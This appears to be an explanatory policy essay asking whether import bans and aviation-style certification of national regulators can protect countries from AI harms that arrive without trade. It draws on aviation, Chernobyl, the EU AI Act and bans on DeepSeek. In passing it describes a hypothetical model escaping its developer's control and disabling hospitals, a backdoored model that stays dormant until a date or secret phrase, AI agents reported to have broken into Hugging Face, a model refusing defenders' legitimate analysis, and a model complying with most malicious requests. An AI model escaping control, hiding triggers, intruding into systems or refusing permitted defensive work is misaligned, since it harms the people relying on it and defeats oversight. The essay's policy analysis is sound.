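# Can shutting uncertified countries out of the market protect anyone from AI risks that cross borders without trade?

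## How aviation certification works and how it was proposed for AI

Governments can bar a foreign product when they distrust the regulator that oversaw it, and they routinely do this with airlines. Barring an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system might not protect anyone, because some of the harms that researchers fear most could reach a country that had never bought or admitted the system.

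Market-access exclusion is a state's refusal to allow products or services from an uncertified country to be sold or used on its territory. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body judges whether a country's regulator meets agreed standards, and that regulator inspects individual firms and products. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed such a system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They also drew on shipping and the international campaign against money laundering, but it is easiest to see in aviation what a ban does and for whom.

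### Who audits, and who bans

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards for air travel and audits its member states to see whether they apply them. Its inspectors examined Costa Rica in October and November 2025. *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI*, in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, reports that an ICAO team brings a list of at least 851 questions covering more than 1,200 standards, recommended practices and pieces of guidance. The inspectors mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the marks are combined into a percentage score for "effective implementation". Costa Rica's score fell from 89.7% in 2017 to 61.9%, and its mark for personnel licensing fell from 91.3% to 39.24%. These figures measure the work of a government office, so they don't show how good Costa Rica's airlines are.

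ICAO publishes its findings and can record a "Significant Safety Concern" when it suspects that a state cannot properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation services. National regulators, not ICAO, decide whom to bar from flying to their countries, and they base those decisions on ICAO's standards.

The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), runs its own check on foreign authorities, the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA). According to an FAA order, the programme grew out of the crash of a foreign airliner in New York in 1990. Inspectors assess eight elements of oversight set by ICAO and listed in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*: aviation legislation, operating regulations, the authority's own organisation, the qualifications of its technical staff, the guidance it gives them, licensing, surveillance,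 and the resolution of safety concerns. The FAA then rates a country Category 1 if its authority licenses and oversees airlines in line with ICAO standards, and Category 2 if it does not, for example because it lacks the necessary laws, enough trained inspectors, or proper records.

Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can prohibit a non-compliant country's airlines from operating in the United States, but the Category 2 rule is narrower. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines that already serve the United States at the time of the assessment may continue at their current level under heightened surveillance, but may not expand or change their services. Airlines that do not yet fly there may not begin. Either group can avoid the restriction by hiring both aircraft and crew from another carrier (a wet lease), provided that the other carrier is American or comes from a Category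 1 country and already has permission to fly to the United States. The FAA (2022) also restricted new partnerships with American airlines when it downgraded Russia in April 2022.

ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) describes how India went through the whole sequence. An ICAO audit in December 2012 raised two Significant Safety Concerns, and by August 2013 ICAO accepted that India had resolved them. The FAA still did its own audit of the Indian regulator that September, followed up in December, and put the country in Category 2 in January 2014. The main problem was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. Indian airlines could keep their existing American services but couldn't add any until India regained Category 1 in April 2015. The FAA therefore takes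 the ICAO audit into account but makes its own decision. It finished a further audit of India on 20 November 2026, and the result will take at least a few months.

The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a country list dated 18 April 2025, puts only nine states in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the six Eastern Caribbean states that share an aviation authority. Venezuela still had the rating in June 2026, when its government was arranging a visit from FAA inspectors, according to Caraota Digital's *¿Los aeropuertos de Venezuela pueden recuperar su "Categoría 1"?*. The list doesn't show how many countries have weak regulators, because since 2013 the FAA has left out countries whose airlines have had no American service or codeshare for four years and whose authorities have had no significant dealings with it. The Democratic Republic of the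 Congo, for example, has no rating.

The European Union's Air Safety List fully bans some airlines from flying to, from or over the EU. In November 2026 it barred 154 airlines, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). Of these, 126 were certified by authorities that the European Commission considers inadequate, in 16 countries, 12 of them African. The other 28 were 22 Russian airlines and six that the Commission banned individually for their own deficiencies, including Iraqi Airways and Air Zimbabwe, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo may fly to the EU only with certain types of aircraft.

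For the 16 countries, the Commission bans airlines because of who regulates them. Its list names 34 Tanzanian airlines, more than for any other country, but these are only examples, and a new Tanzanian airline would be banned from its first day even if its fleet had no faults. The Commission sometimes exempts particular airlines. For example, it bars all of Angola's airlines except TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo. The FAA and the Commission do not always agree about a country. Suriname was in Category 1 on the FAA's April 2025 list, but two months later the Commission added it to its own list, along with Tanzania.

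### Why a ban protects the state that imposes it

An unsafe airliner can hurt only people who are near it, and most of the people it endangers are on board. The American programme was a response to the 1990 crash of Avianca Flight 52, from Colombia, which ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York. The crash killed 73 of the 158 people on board and nobody on the ground. In June 2025, Air India Flight 171 crashed into a medical college hostel seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London Gatwick. It killed 260 people, 241 on the aircraft and 19 on the ground, according to ETV Bharat. Few airline accidents are worse for bystanders, yet 93% of the dead were on board. Two crashes can't replace worldwide figures, but they show why a regulator that wants to prevent deaths thinks first of passengers.

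Passengers are also the people a ban protects. If the Commission bars an airline, nobody can fly into Brussels on it from the first day of the ban, even if the airline's home authority never hires another inspector. The disruption is modest because another carrier can usually fly the route. KT Press points out that travellers from Tanzania and the Congo can still reach Europe on approved airlines.

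The protective effect of exclusion is the harm that the excluding state avoids because people do not use the excluded product on its territory. The incentive effect is the harm avoided because exclusion, or the threat of it, leads another state to regulate better. For example, an airline's home government may tighten its oversight because it dislikes a ban or fears one, which makes the airline safer everywhere. The European Commission claims both effects for its list, saying that countries under scrutiny tend to improve in order to stay off it. How well the record supports this is a separate question.

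A ban's protective effect can begin decades before its incentive effect shows any result. Kyrgyzstan's airlines went onto the European ban list in 2006 and came off it in June 2026, when the Commission recognised the progress of the country's aviation authority. Whatever prompted the Kyrgyz government to act, the ban kept those airlines out of European airspace for all twenty years. The protective effect does not need the targeted state's cooperation, which the incentive effect depends on entirely.

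Even in aviation, the protection is incomplete. Accidents can kill people who aren't on board, as with the 19 who died on the ground at Ahmedabad. The European list bans overflight, so it protects people on the ground in Belgium from a Congolese aircraft much as it protects passengers, but it doesn't protect people on the ground in the Congo. Certification also makes accidents less likely without ruling them out. No list would have helped in Ahmedabad, because India was in Category 1 and Air India was free to fly to London.

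Banning unsafe airlines also leaves passengers exposed to mid-air collisions, which can happen even when their own airline has done everything right. On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The Russian crew had followed an instruction to descend from a controller at the Swiss air traffic company in Zurich, while their collision-avoidance system was instructing them to climb. A ban on Russian carriers would have kept one of the two aircraft out of German skies, but much of the fault lay with air traffic control in Switzerland, a country no European regulator would have thought of excluding.

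The largest gap in an airline ban is probably that it doesn't protect citizens travelling abroad. A banned airline can still fly at home and to any country that admits it, and European tourists can board it there. The European Commission therefore also lists airlines that never fly to the EU, as a warning, and the FAA publishes its ratings partly for American citizens on international flights. A warning is weaker than a ban because travellers have to notice it. In a survey that accompanied the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), half of Europeans knew of the list and 12% checked it before flying. Only 8% said they would book with a listed airline, which is encouraging, though this is only what people say they would do once they know an airline is listed.

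A government can sometimes go further and restrict its own country's flights. In 2015, after a Russian charter flight from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in Sinai, the United Kingdom stopped all UK flights to and from the resort. The ban kept British holidaymakers off flights from an airport their government no longer trusted, but it could not stop a Briton already in Egypt from boarding a local plane.

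### The proposal for AI

The 2023 proposal centres on an International AI Organization (IAIO), which does not exist. It would focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Trager and colleagues use the term for models that have broad training and broad uses and are capable enough to endanger public safety.

They limit the scheme to civilian AI. It excludes anything a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. They chose this limit on practical grounds, because private firms were producing most of the leading models, they expected the serious risks to appear first in that sector, and arms control is slow and often fails.

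The IAIO would first write standards with national regulators, advised by industry and academics. It would then certify states whose governments showed that they had written the standards into law and could enforce them. For the enforcement requirement, the proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, which tests whether a country's system achieves a defined set of results. A state too small or too poor to supervise AI companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them on its behalf, while keeping the power to punish them.

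Member states would enforce the certificate by passing laws against importing goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. This reaches much further than an airline ban. The Commission excludes flights, which are easy to identify, but the AI rule would depend on a product's history. In one formulation, any AI involved in developing the product must have been trained in a certified jurisdiction. Read literally, this would shut out a chatbot from an uncertified country and also a gearbox that engineers elsewhere had designed with the help of a model trained there. A customs officer could not tell this by inspecting the gearbox. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that the legal tools would have to evolve. Their basic design also doesn't allow an exception like TAAG's. Market access would depend on the state's certificate,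 so even a careful developer would be shut out if its country were uncertified.

Certified states could also use export controls, which restrict sending goods, software or technology abroad, to withhold specialised chips and other inputs from uncertified states. An appendix argues that world trade law would permit both kinds of restriction, because it lets governments act for safety and essential security as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism.

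Under any such arrangement, a state can free-ride by benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. Suppose two certified states have promised to refuse AI from a third. The first keeps its promise and pays more for its software. The second keeps buying from the third, and has little to fear unless others find the political will to punish it. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. The second state would then lose its own certificate for buying from the third, and with it access to the first state's market. Enforcement would become the default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

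They acknowledge that a core group of states would need more political will to launch the stricter version, and that if one of a few key markets later left, others might follow until little of the regime remained. The full proposal therefore treats the condition as optional, to apply after some lead time. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack for a wider audience, is firmer. It says a commitment to ban imports "would be" one of the standards and a ban on exporting inputs "could be" another.

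Under the sample standards, a certified state would have to require three licences. The first covers developing and deploying any frontier model that takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). Before creating the model, the developer would have to describe the training procedure, data and hardware to its regulator, which would need the technical means to check that the work had run on the declared hardware. The second covers firms that train large models and would depend on their security and past compliance. The third covers data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 high-end chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

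Licensing development has no real counterpart in the airline bans, which restrict where an aircraft flies. A badly maintained plane in a hangar in Kinshasa endangers nobody in Europe, but a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy exactly, steal and move over the internet, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did. Trager and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to prevent all unauthorised use of a model once it exists, so they want the regulator involved before training starts. Certified states would do this through licensing, but an uncertified state might not require a licence, and the import ban would apply only when somebody tried to sell the result abroad.

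Those who proposed certification for AI cite aviation's record as evidence that the model can transfer: 41 civil accidents worldwide in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, with many thousand times as many passengers. Safety did improve, but over those 75 years engineers also replaced nearly everything about the aircraft and how crews navigate them. The two totals are therefore not enough to determine how much the audits contributed, let alone the bans.

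According to the proposal, all states "can protect themselves from the harms of AI" and keep their access to an international market. As with airlines, this works for products that do their damage where people use them, such as a biased hiring tool or an unreliable medical system. A state that refuses such a product protects its citizens from it, whatever the producer's government does. But the proposal also warns of biological agents "released far from where they are designed" and of scams aimed at people in any country. A state could not count on refusing uncertified imports to protect it from those. It would depend on the incentive effect, in which another government decides that access to foreign markets is worth the trouble of regulating, or on export controls that keep the dangerous system from being built.

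## Why an import ban misses harms that arrive without imports

Suppose every certified state bans AI from uncertified countries and enforces the ban perfectly. A company in an uncertified country trains a frontier model and uses it only in its own offices. The company then loses control of the model, which acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot promptly stop. Copies spread over the internet and disable hospital computers in a certified state. Nobody there had bought the model or anything designed with it, so there was no import for the ban to block.

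This complaint is more serious than the usual one about trade restrictions, that smugglers get round them. Better enforcement would deal with smuggling, but it wouldn't have helped the hospitals. An unsafe airline mostly endangers its own passengers, whereas the company in the example could do harm without customers in the certified state or permission from that state's government.

The objection also gets stronger as the harm gets worse. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for a Canadian think tank, accepts that governments can manage many AI problems on their own. But it singles out two risks that could be both global and extreme, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control, and argues that a government may be unable to keep its own citizens safe from them unless it cooperates with others. If this is right, an import ban does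 least against these two risks.

### Routes that bypass the border

A non-trade path is a route by which AI harm reaches a country that has not bought or admitted the system. The hospital example involved an accident during internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without any sale. Internal deployment is normal practice. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. It also cites a 2026 estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that companies' internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. Some models may never leave the company.

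One use that concerns Pistillo is designing and training more capable successors. A model doing that work might need its developer's code, large amounts of computing power, and information about the company's security and oversight systems. With that access, it could do a lot of damage before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Accidents can also happen earlier, during training, if developers let an unfinished model use tools or reach the internet.

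People can also cause harm deliberately from abroad. A group in an uncertified country could use a model there to design a pathogen and release it, and infected travellers would carry the disease into countries that had banned the model. A cyberattack could reach those countries over the internet. An import ban wouldn't stop either attacker from using the model, because it controls access only in the country that imposes it. The model doesn't have to be an obvious weapon. Trager and colleagues cite work on drug discovery in which small changes to an existing system for designing molecules produced unexpectedly dangerous capabilities. AI will help defenders too, though Cass-Beggs and colleagues doubt that defences will always keep pace.

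A thief can steal a model from a country with good rules. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fit on consumer-grade storage. Someone who copies them from a licensed laboratory in a certified state has the whole model and can run it without the developer's supervision. An import ban cannot prevent this, because the developer was certified and the thief may not want to sell anything.

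An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. A government could treat the download as an import. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models already count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market if people there can download it. This gives the Commission some influence over a publisher that wants to do business in Europe, but little over a student in Lyon who finds a copy elsewhere, and none over a criminal who downloads the model outside the EU and uses it to attack a bank in Lyon.

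Competition can cause harm in certified states even without an accident or attacker abroad. If a lightly regulated foreign company skips months of testing, its rivals in certified states may shorten their own tests to keep up, and any resulting harm would come from a domestic product. Trager and colleagues warn that governments under the same pressure may loosen their rules to favour national firms. An import ban relieves some of this pressure because the foreign company can't take customers in the certified market, but the firms still compete in every other market and for investors and staff. Military rivalry could be harsher, with states that are behind the most tempted to cut corners, and the certification proposal doesn't cover military AI.

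Trager and colleagues argue for international governance because accidents and misuse can hurt people in other countries, thieves can copy models, and competition can erode safety. Several of their sample standards would directly address risks that spread without trade. Developers would have to give regulators advance notice of a frontier model and guard against unauthorised copying of its weights, and data centres would need strong cybersecurity.

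These rules should make accidents and thefts less likely in a certified state, but they would have no effect in an uncertified state unless its government wanted a certificate. The proposal therefore takes the objection into account, but the objection still limits the claim that certification lets every state protect itself.

### How much harm a ban can remove

Let T be the harm that a country can expect to suffer through trade, and S the harm that it can expect whatever it imports. Without a ban it suffers T + S. Let e be the rate at which the country enforces the ban, so that the ban removes eT. Let r be the share of S that disappears because the ban leads foreign governments to make their companies comply with better rules. Then:

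harm avoided = eT + rS

Here eT is the protective effect and rS is the incentive effect. (Foreign compliance would also make banned products that slip through less dangerous. Where enforcement is good this is a small amount, and the formula leaves it out.)

In both of the following cases, the total harm is 100 and the ban is 90% effective against trade. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. In the aviation-like case, T is 95 and S is 5, close to the split between passengers and bystanders among the dead at Ahmedabad. In the catastrophic-AI case, T is 5 and S is 95.

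| Illustrative case | T | S | Harm avoided if r = 0 | Harm avoided if r = 0.2 | Harm avoided if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation-like | 95 | 5 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 88 |
| Catastrophic AI | 5 | 95 | 4.5 | 23.5 | 52 |

If foreign governments ignore the ban completely, it still removes 85.5 of the 100 units of harm in the aviation-like case, but only 4.5 in the AI case. Perfect enforcement would raise the AI figure only to 5. For the ban to remove 85.5 units in the AI case too, foreign compliance would have to eliminate about 85% of the harm that arrives without trade.

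The two cases also call for different priorities. Raising enforcement by ten percentage points avoids another 9.5 units of harm in the aviation-like case but only 0.5 in the AI case, while raising r by ten points avoids 0.5 units in the aviation-like case and 9.5 in the AI case. A government facing the AI case should therefore be willing to accept weaker enforcement of the ban in return for influence abroad. If enforcement fell from 90% to 50%, the country would lose 2 units of protection, which a rise in r of just over two percentage points would offset.

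The totals of 100 don't reflect differences in scale. A catastrophe could be so much worse than a series of plane crashes that preventing 4.5% of the harm from it would save more lives than preventing 85.5% of the harm from unsafe airlines. So a small T doesn't justify dropping a ban that costs little, though it is a reason not to rely on the ban as the main defence.

Someone could also dispute the split itself. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that operators may find an AI system hard to switch off once something important, such as financial markets, depends on it. They also describe a slower loss of control, in which AI systems gradually outcompete people by working faster and more cheaply. A country that had refused those systems would depend on them less, so some of this harm belongs in T. If T were 40, the ban would avoid 36 units even with no response from abroad. The case against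 exclusion is therefore strongest for sudden catastrophes that begin with a developer, an attacker or a thief, and weaker for harms that require a country to adopt the technology first. When S is large, the answer depends mostly on the size of r, which is a separate question.

### Chernobyl

Trager and colleagues mention Chernobyl as one of the accidents that changed how people around the world saw nuclear power, and suggest AI companies might support regulation to avoid a similar backlash. The accident is also a real case of harm arriving both through imports and without them. Western Europe responded with an import ban, but fallout also reached it on the wind.

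The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and released radioactive material for about ten days. On 28 April, before the Soviet government had announced the accident, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, roughly 1,100 kilometres away. The European Community suspended imports of many fresh foods from the Soviet Union and six other countries in eastern Europe on 12 May, after the main releases had ended.

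On 30 May the Community replaced the suspension with limits, in Council Regulation 1707/86. Imported milk and baby food could contain up to 370 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of radioactive caesium per kilogram, and other food up to 600. This barrier was workable because inspectors could test a consignment of milk powder or mushrooms and turn it back if it was over the limit. The EU has kept the same limits for imports, under a regulation that runs until 2030.

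The limits did not affect the caesium that rain had already washed onto Europe's own fields. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, reported that more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe had received over 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre. More than 70% of that area was in those three countries. In a 2000 report, the UN's scientific committee on radiation estimated that the area above that level also included about 12,000 square kilometres in Sweden, 11,500 in Finland and 8,600 in Austria. None of these three countries belonged to the Community in 1986, but neither membership nor import rules would have changed where the rain fell.

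The United Kingdom, as a member, applied the import limits but still had to restrict its own farmers, because caesium had fallen on upland pasture in places such as Cumbria and north Wales, more than 2,000 kilometres from the reactor. From June 1986 the government kept sheep with more than 1,000 becquerels per kilogram out of the food supply. At their widest, the controls covered nearly 10,000 farms and more than four million sheep. The last controls ended in 2012.

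Rules on British sheep protected British shoppers from the Chernobyl fallout. A government can often reduce harm that has already reached its territory, but not by inspecting imports. For AI, it might secure hospital networks or prepare vaccines. Chernobyl may be a mild comparison in one respect, because a computer attack doesn't weaken with distance as fallout generally does.

### Models that nobody places on the European market

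The EU can already exclude AI models from its market. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. This isn't jurisdictional certification, because the Commission judges the model and its provider, not the provider's home regulator. But the duties it enforces depend on the market in much the same way.

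The AI Act places these duties on any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use there as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

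A company that plans to sell an AI model in Europe has duties long before the sale. The European Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general capabilities, and it expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. The provider may have to notify the Commission before the run is finished, because the provider can estimate in advance how much computation the run will use. The European market therefore gives the Commission some influence over training in California well before anyone in Europe uses the model.

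An import ban's influence is much less certain when a company keeps its model to itself. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes", as long as the company does not need those processes to supply a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The sentence after that exempts models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. If a company used an unreleased model to write code for its successor, it could cite the exemptions for internal processes and research, while a regulator could cite the sentence on systemic risk.

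Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. But the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

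Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers models used only inside a company, but finds the argument that it does fairly persuasive. Companies usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions, and under Recital 97 a company that puts such a system into service has also placed the model on the market. The Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the same analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads this exemption narrowly and would not extend it to research aimed at a product. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

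Even these broad readings need some connection with the EU, such as a company supplying its internal system for use there, employing people there who use it, or sending them its output. If engineers in Dublin work with a foreign company's internal coding agent, the Act may well apply. The company whose model disabled the hospitals has no such connection. It trains the model at home, its staff use it there to build better models, and nobody in the EU uses the model or its output. None of Pistillo's arguments seems to cover this company.

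The position might change if the company later sold a successor in Europe. The Commission could then argue that the internal model had been essential to providing the product, but by then the company might have been running that model for months. The company could also stay out of the European market. Even if the Commission won the legal argument against a company with no European business, it could only ban the company from a market it had never entered, or fine it with no European assets to collect from.

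California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, as Apollo Research notes. Several leading developers are headquartered in the state, so California can enforce such a rule before they sell anything. A country that only imports AI would have to persuade the developer's home government to pass a similar law.

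## What an import ban does protect against

A country with no influence over a foreign developer can still decide what runs in its own power stations, hospitals and ministries. An AI system can do the most damage where people have given it access. If a grid operator lets a foreign model open and close circuit breakers, a fault in the model, or an order from its developer's government, could cut off a city's power. Without that access, the same model on a server abroad would first have to break into the operator's network, and the operator would have a chance to stop it.

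The US Commerce Department reasoned similarly in June 2024, when it banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software needs privileged access to a computer, and Russian law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. The department therefore found the risk unacceptable however well the software worked, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). An AI agent that maintains a hospital's servers may need just as much access.

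A ban also keeps out faults that a buyer might not notice. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The finding doesn't show that anyone planted the flaws, but a bank that uses the code is exposed either way. Senator Cotton's office objects that large American defence contractors write military software with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent is based on Kimi, another Chinese model. Banning the model wouldn't repair any flawed code it has already written, which would stay in use until somebody found the flaw.

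An import ban can also help protect residents' data and limit foreign influence on their opinions. DeepSeek's own service stores users' prompts on servers in China. Running a copy of the model on a domestic server avoids this, but *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that the copy still denies that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened. A ban would keep such answers out of search engines and office software, though the Chinese government could still spread the same claims through social media accounts run from abroad.

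A ban provides this protection only to the extent that the replacement is safer than the banned model. A hospital that has to drop a Chinese model will probably buy an American one, which could also fail or leak. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warns that a US ban on the leading Chinese models could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. If most hospitals then relied on the same two companies, one bad update could disable more of them at once.

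### Catastrophes that depend on domestic use

An import ban can prevent catastrophes that require many installations of a foreign model in the target country. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a model trained to behave normally until a certain date and then corrupt whatever system it manages. If 2,000 hospitals and water companies run the model, they all fail on the same day and cannot help one another. Mass manipulation through assistants that people consult every day also requires many installations, as does the slower loss of control that Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe.

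A pathogen designed abroad can harm a country where nobody has installed a foreign model, and so can a model that escapes from its developer's offices. Cyberattacks from abroad depend partly on trade. Attackers don't need their victims to use any particular model, but they will get in more easily if a foreign coding tool has left flaws in the victims' software or a foreign agent already holds their passwords. That extra damage belongs in T, the harm that arrives through trade.

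A ban can also take tools away from defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff asked an American model to help analyse the attack, but it refused because its safeguards treated the request as hacking. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that the staff then did the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on the company's own computers.

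### What governments have banned so far

Most bans on Chinese models apply to governments' own computers. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA, Texas and Virginia also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it that February. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed barring DeepSeek and other Chinese models from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

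In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order, issued over the summer, telling federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. Private businesses and individuals may still use them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products if they were developed using DeepSeek. This is a small version of the supply-chain rule that Trager and colleagues propose. It leaves suppliers to find out what their products contain, and contractors must make reasonable inquiries into their supply chains, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

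The department is counting on the order's protective effect, since its reasons concern what could happen to an agency that uses DeepSeek. Prompts could carry sensitive information to China, where the government has wide powers to demand it, and the models "may contain malware", according to a passage quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too. The reported reasons do not include an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

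A few governments have also acted against DeepSeek's consumer app on privacy grounds. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, around the time the app disappeared from the country's app stores. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended from February to April 2025, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

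The United States has gone further with AI that comes inside a machine. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new foreign-made models of mobile robots, which cannot be sold without its authorisation. Robots already on sale are not affected. According to The National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the rule applies even to robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, and its definition of a robot includes the model weights that control it. The supporting security assessment cites an incident in which somebody remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes.

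The United States still had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models on the day of the robot decision, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list and making American companies liable for hosting their models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. China is stricter about American models. It has approved none, although Chinese researchers often use them through foreign proxies, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026).

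### Banning a file that people can download

A government can stop a robot at the port but cannot recall model weights that people have already copied. Individuals could also easily evade a ban on DeepSeek's website by using a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises the user's location. Limits on apps and payments would still have some effect, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

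Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative later hosted in Europe. More retraining weakens the case for treating a model as Chinese, but a hidden fault might survive it.

Some models are easier to control because of their size. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. They fit on an ordinary hard disk, but holding them in memory to run the model takes at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users would have to rent those chips from a cloud company, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies an existing Commerce Department programme that could bar American firms from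 hosting Chinese models. A hosting ban couldn't do much about smaller models that people run on their own laptops.

Hospitals, banks and electricity companies have lawyers and auditors, and they would mostly obey an import ban. Even if every hobbyist ignored the ban, it could still keep a model out of the power grid, and much of its protection comes from keeping models out of systems like that. It would do far less against deliberate misuse. In one test that TechRepublic describes, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. This is a good reason to worry about who has the DeepSeek model, but an import rule is unlikely to deter a fraudster who wants its help.

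### Testing models instead of banning them

*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes that the United States test every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model would have to pass before it entered the market, and regulators could withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. China could hardly object in principle, since it already makes developers submit models for screening before public release, although that screening is for political content. Ideally, under the proposal, a neutral international agency would do the testing and every government would accept its results. Unlike the IAIO, which would judge regulators, this agency would judge the models themselves.

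*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, in the same outlet, is more hostile to Chinese models but also rejects an immediate ban, arguing that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies. It proposes that the government publish test results, turn them into standards, and use those standards to decide which models to restrict and for which uses. It predicts that, on present evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing. Testing need not take long, since the American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3 within days.

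A ban on a developer can keep out a dangerous model even if nobody has found the fault in it. Testing may miss such a fault, because a model that misbehaves when given a secret phrase may pass every test that doesn't include the phrase. Testing still has one clear advantage over a ban based on nationality, which is that it can catch a dangerous American model and admit a safe Chinese one. It is probably enough for a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but a government could reasonably refuse to buy software that controls a power station from a supplier it doesn't trust, even if the tests find nothing.

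Tests at the border, like a ban, don't prevent accidents during training or protect against models that a developer never sells. A model that fails the test is banned, and its file is as hard to recall as it would be under an import ban.

### How trade law would treat a ban

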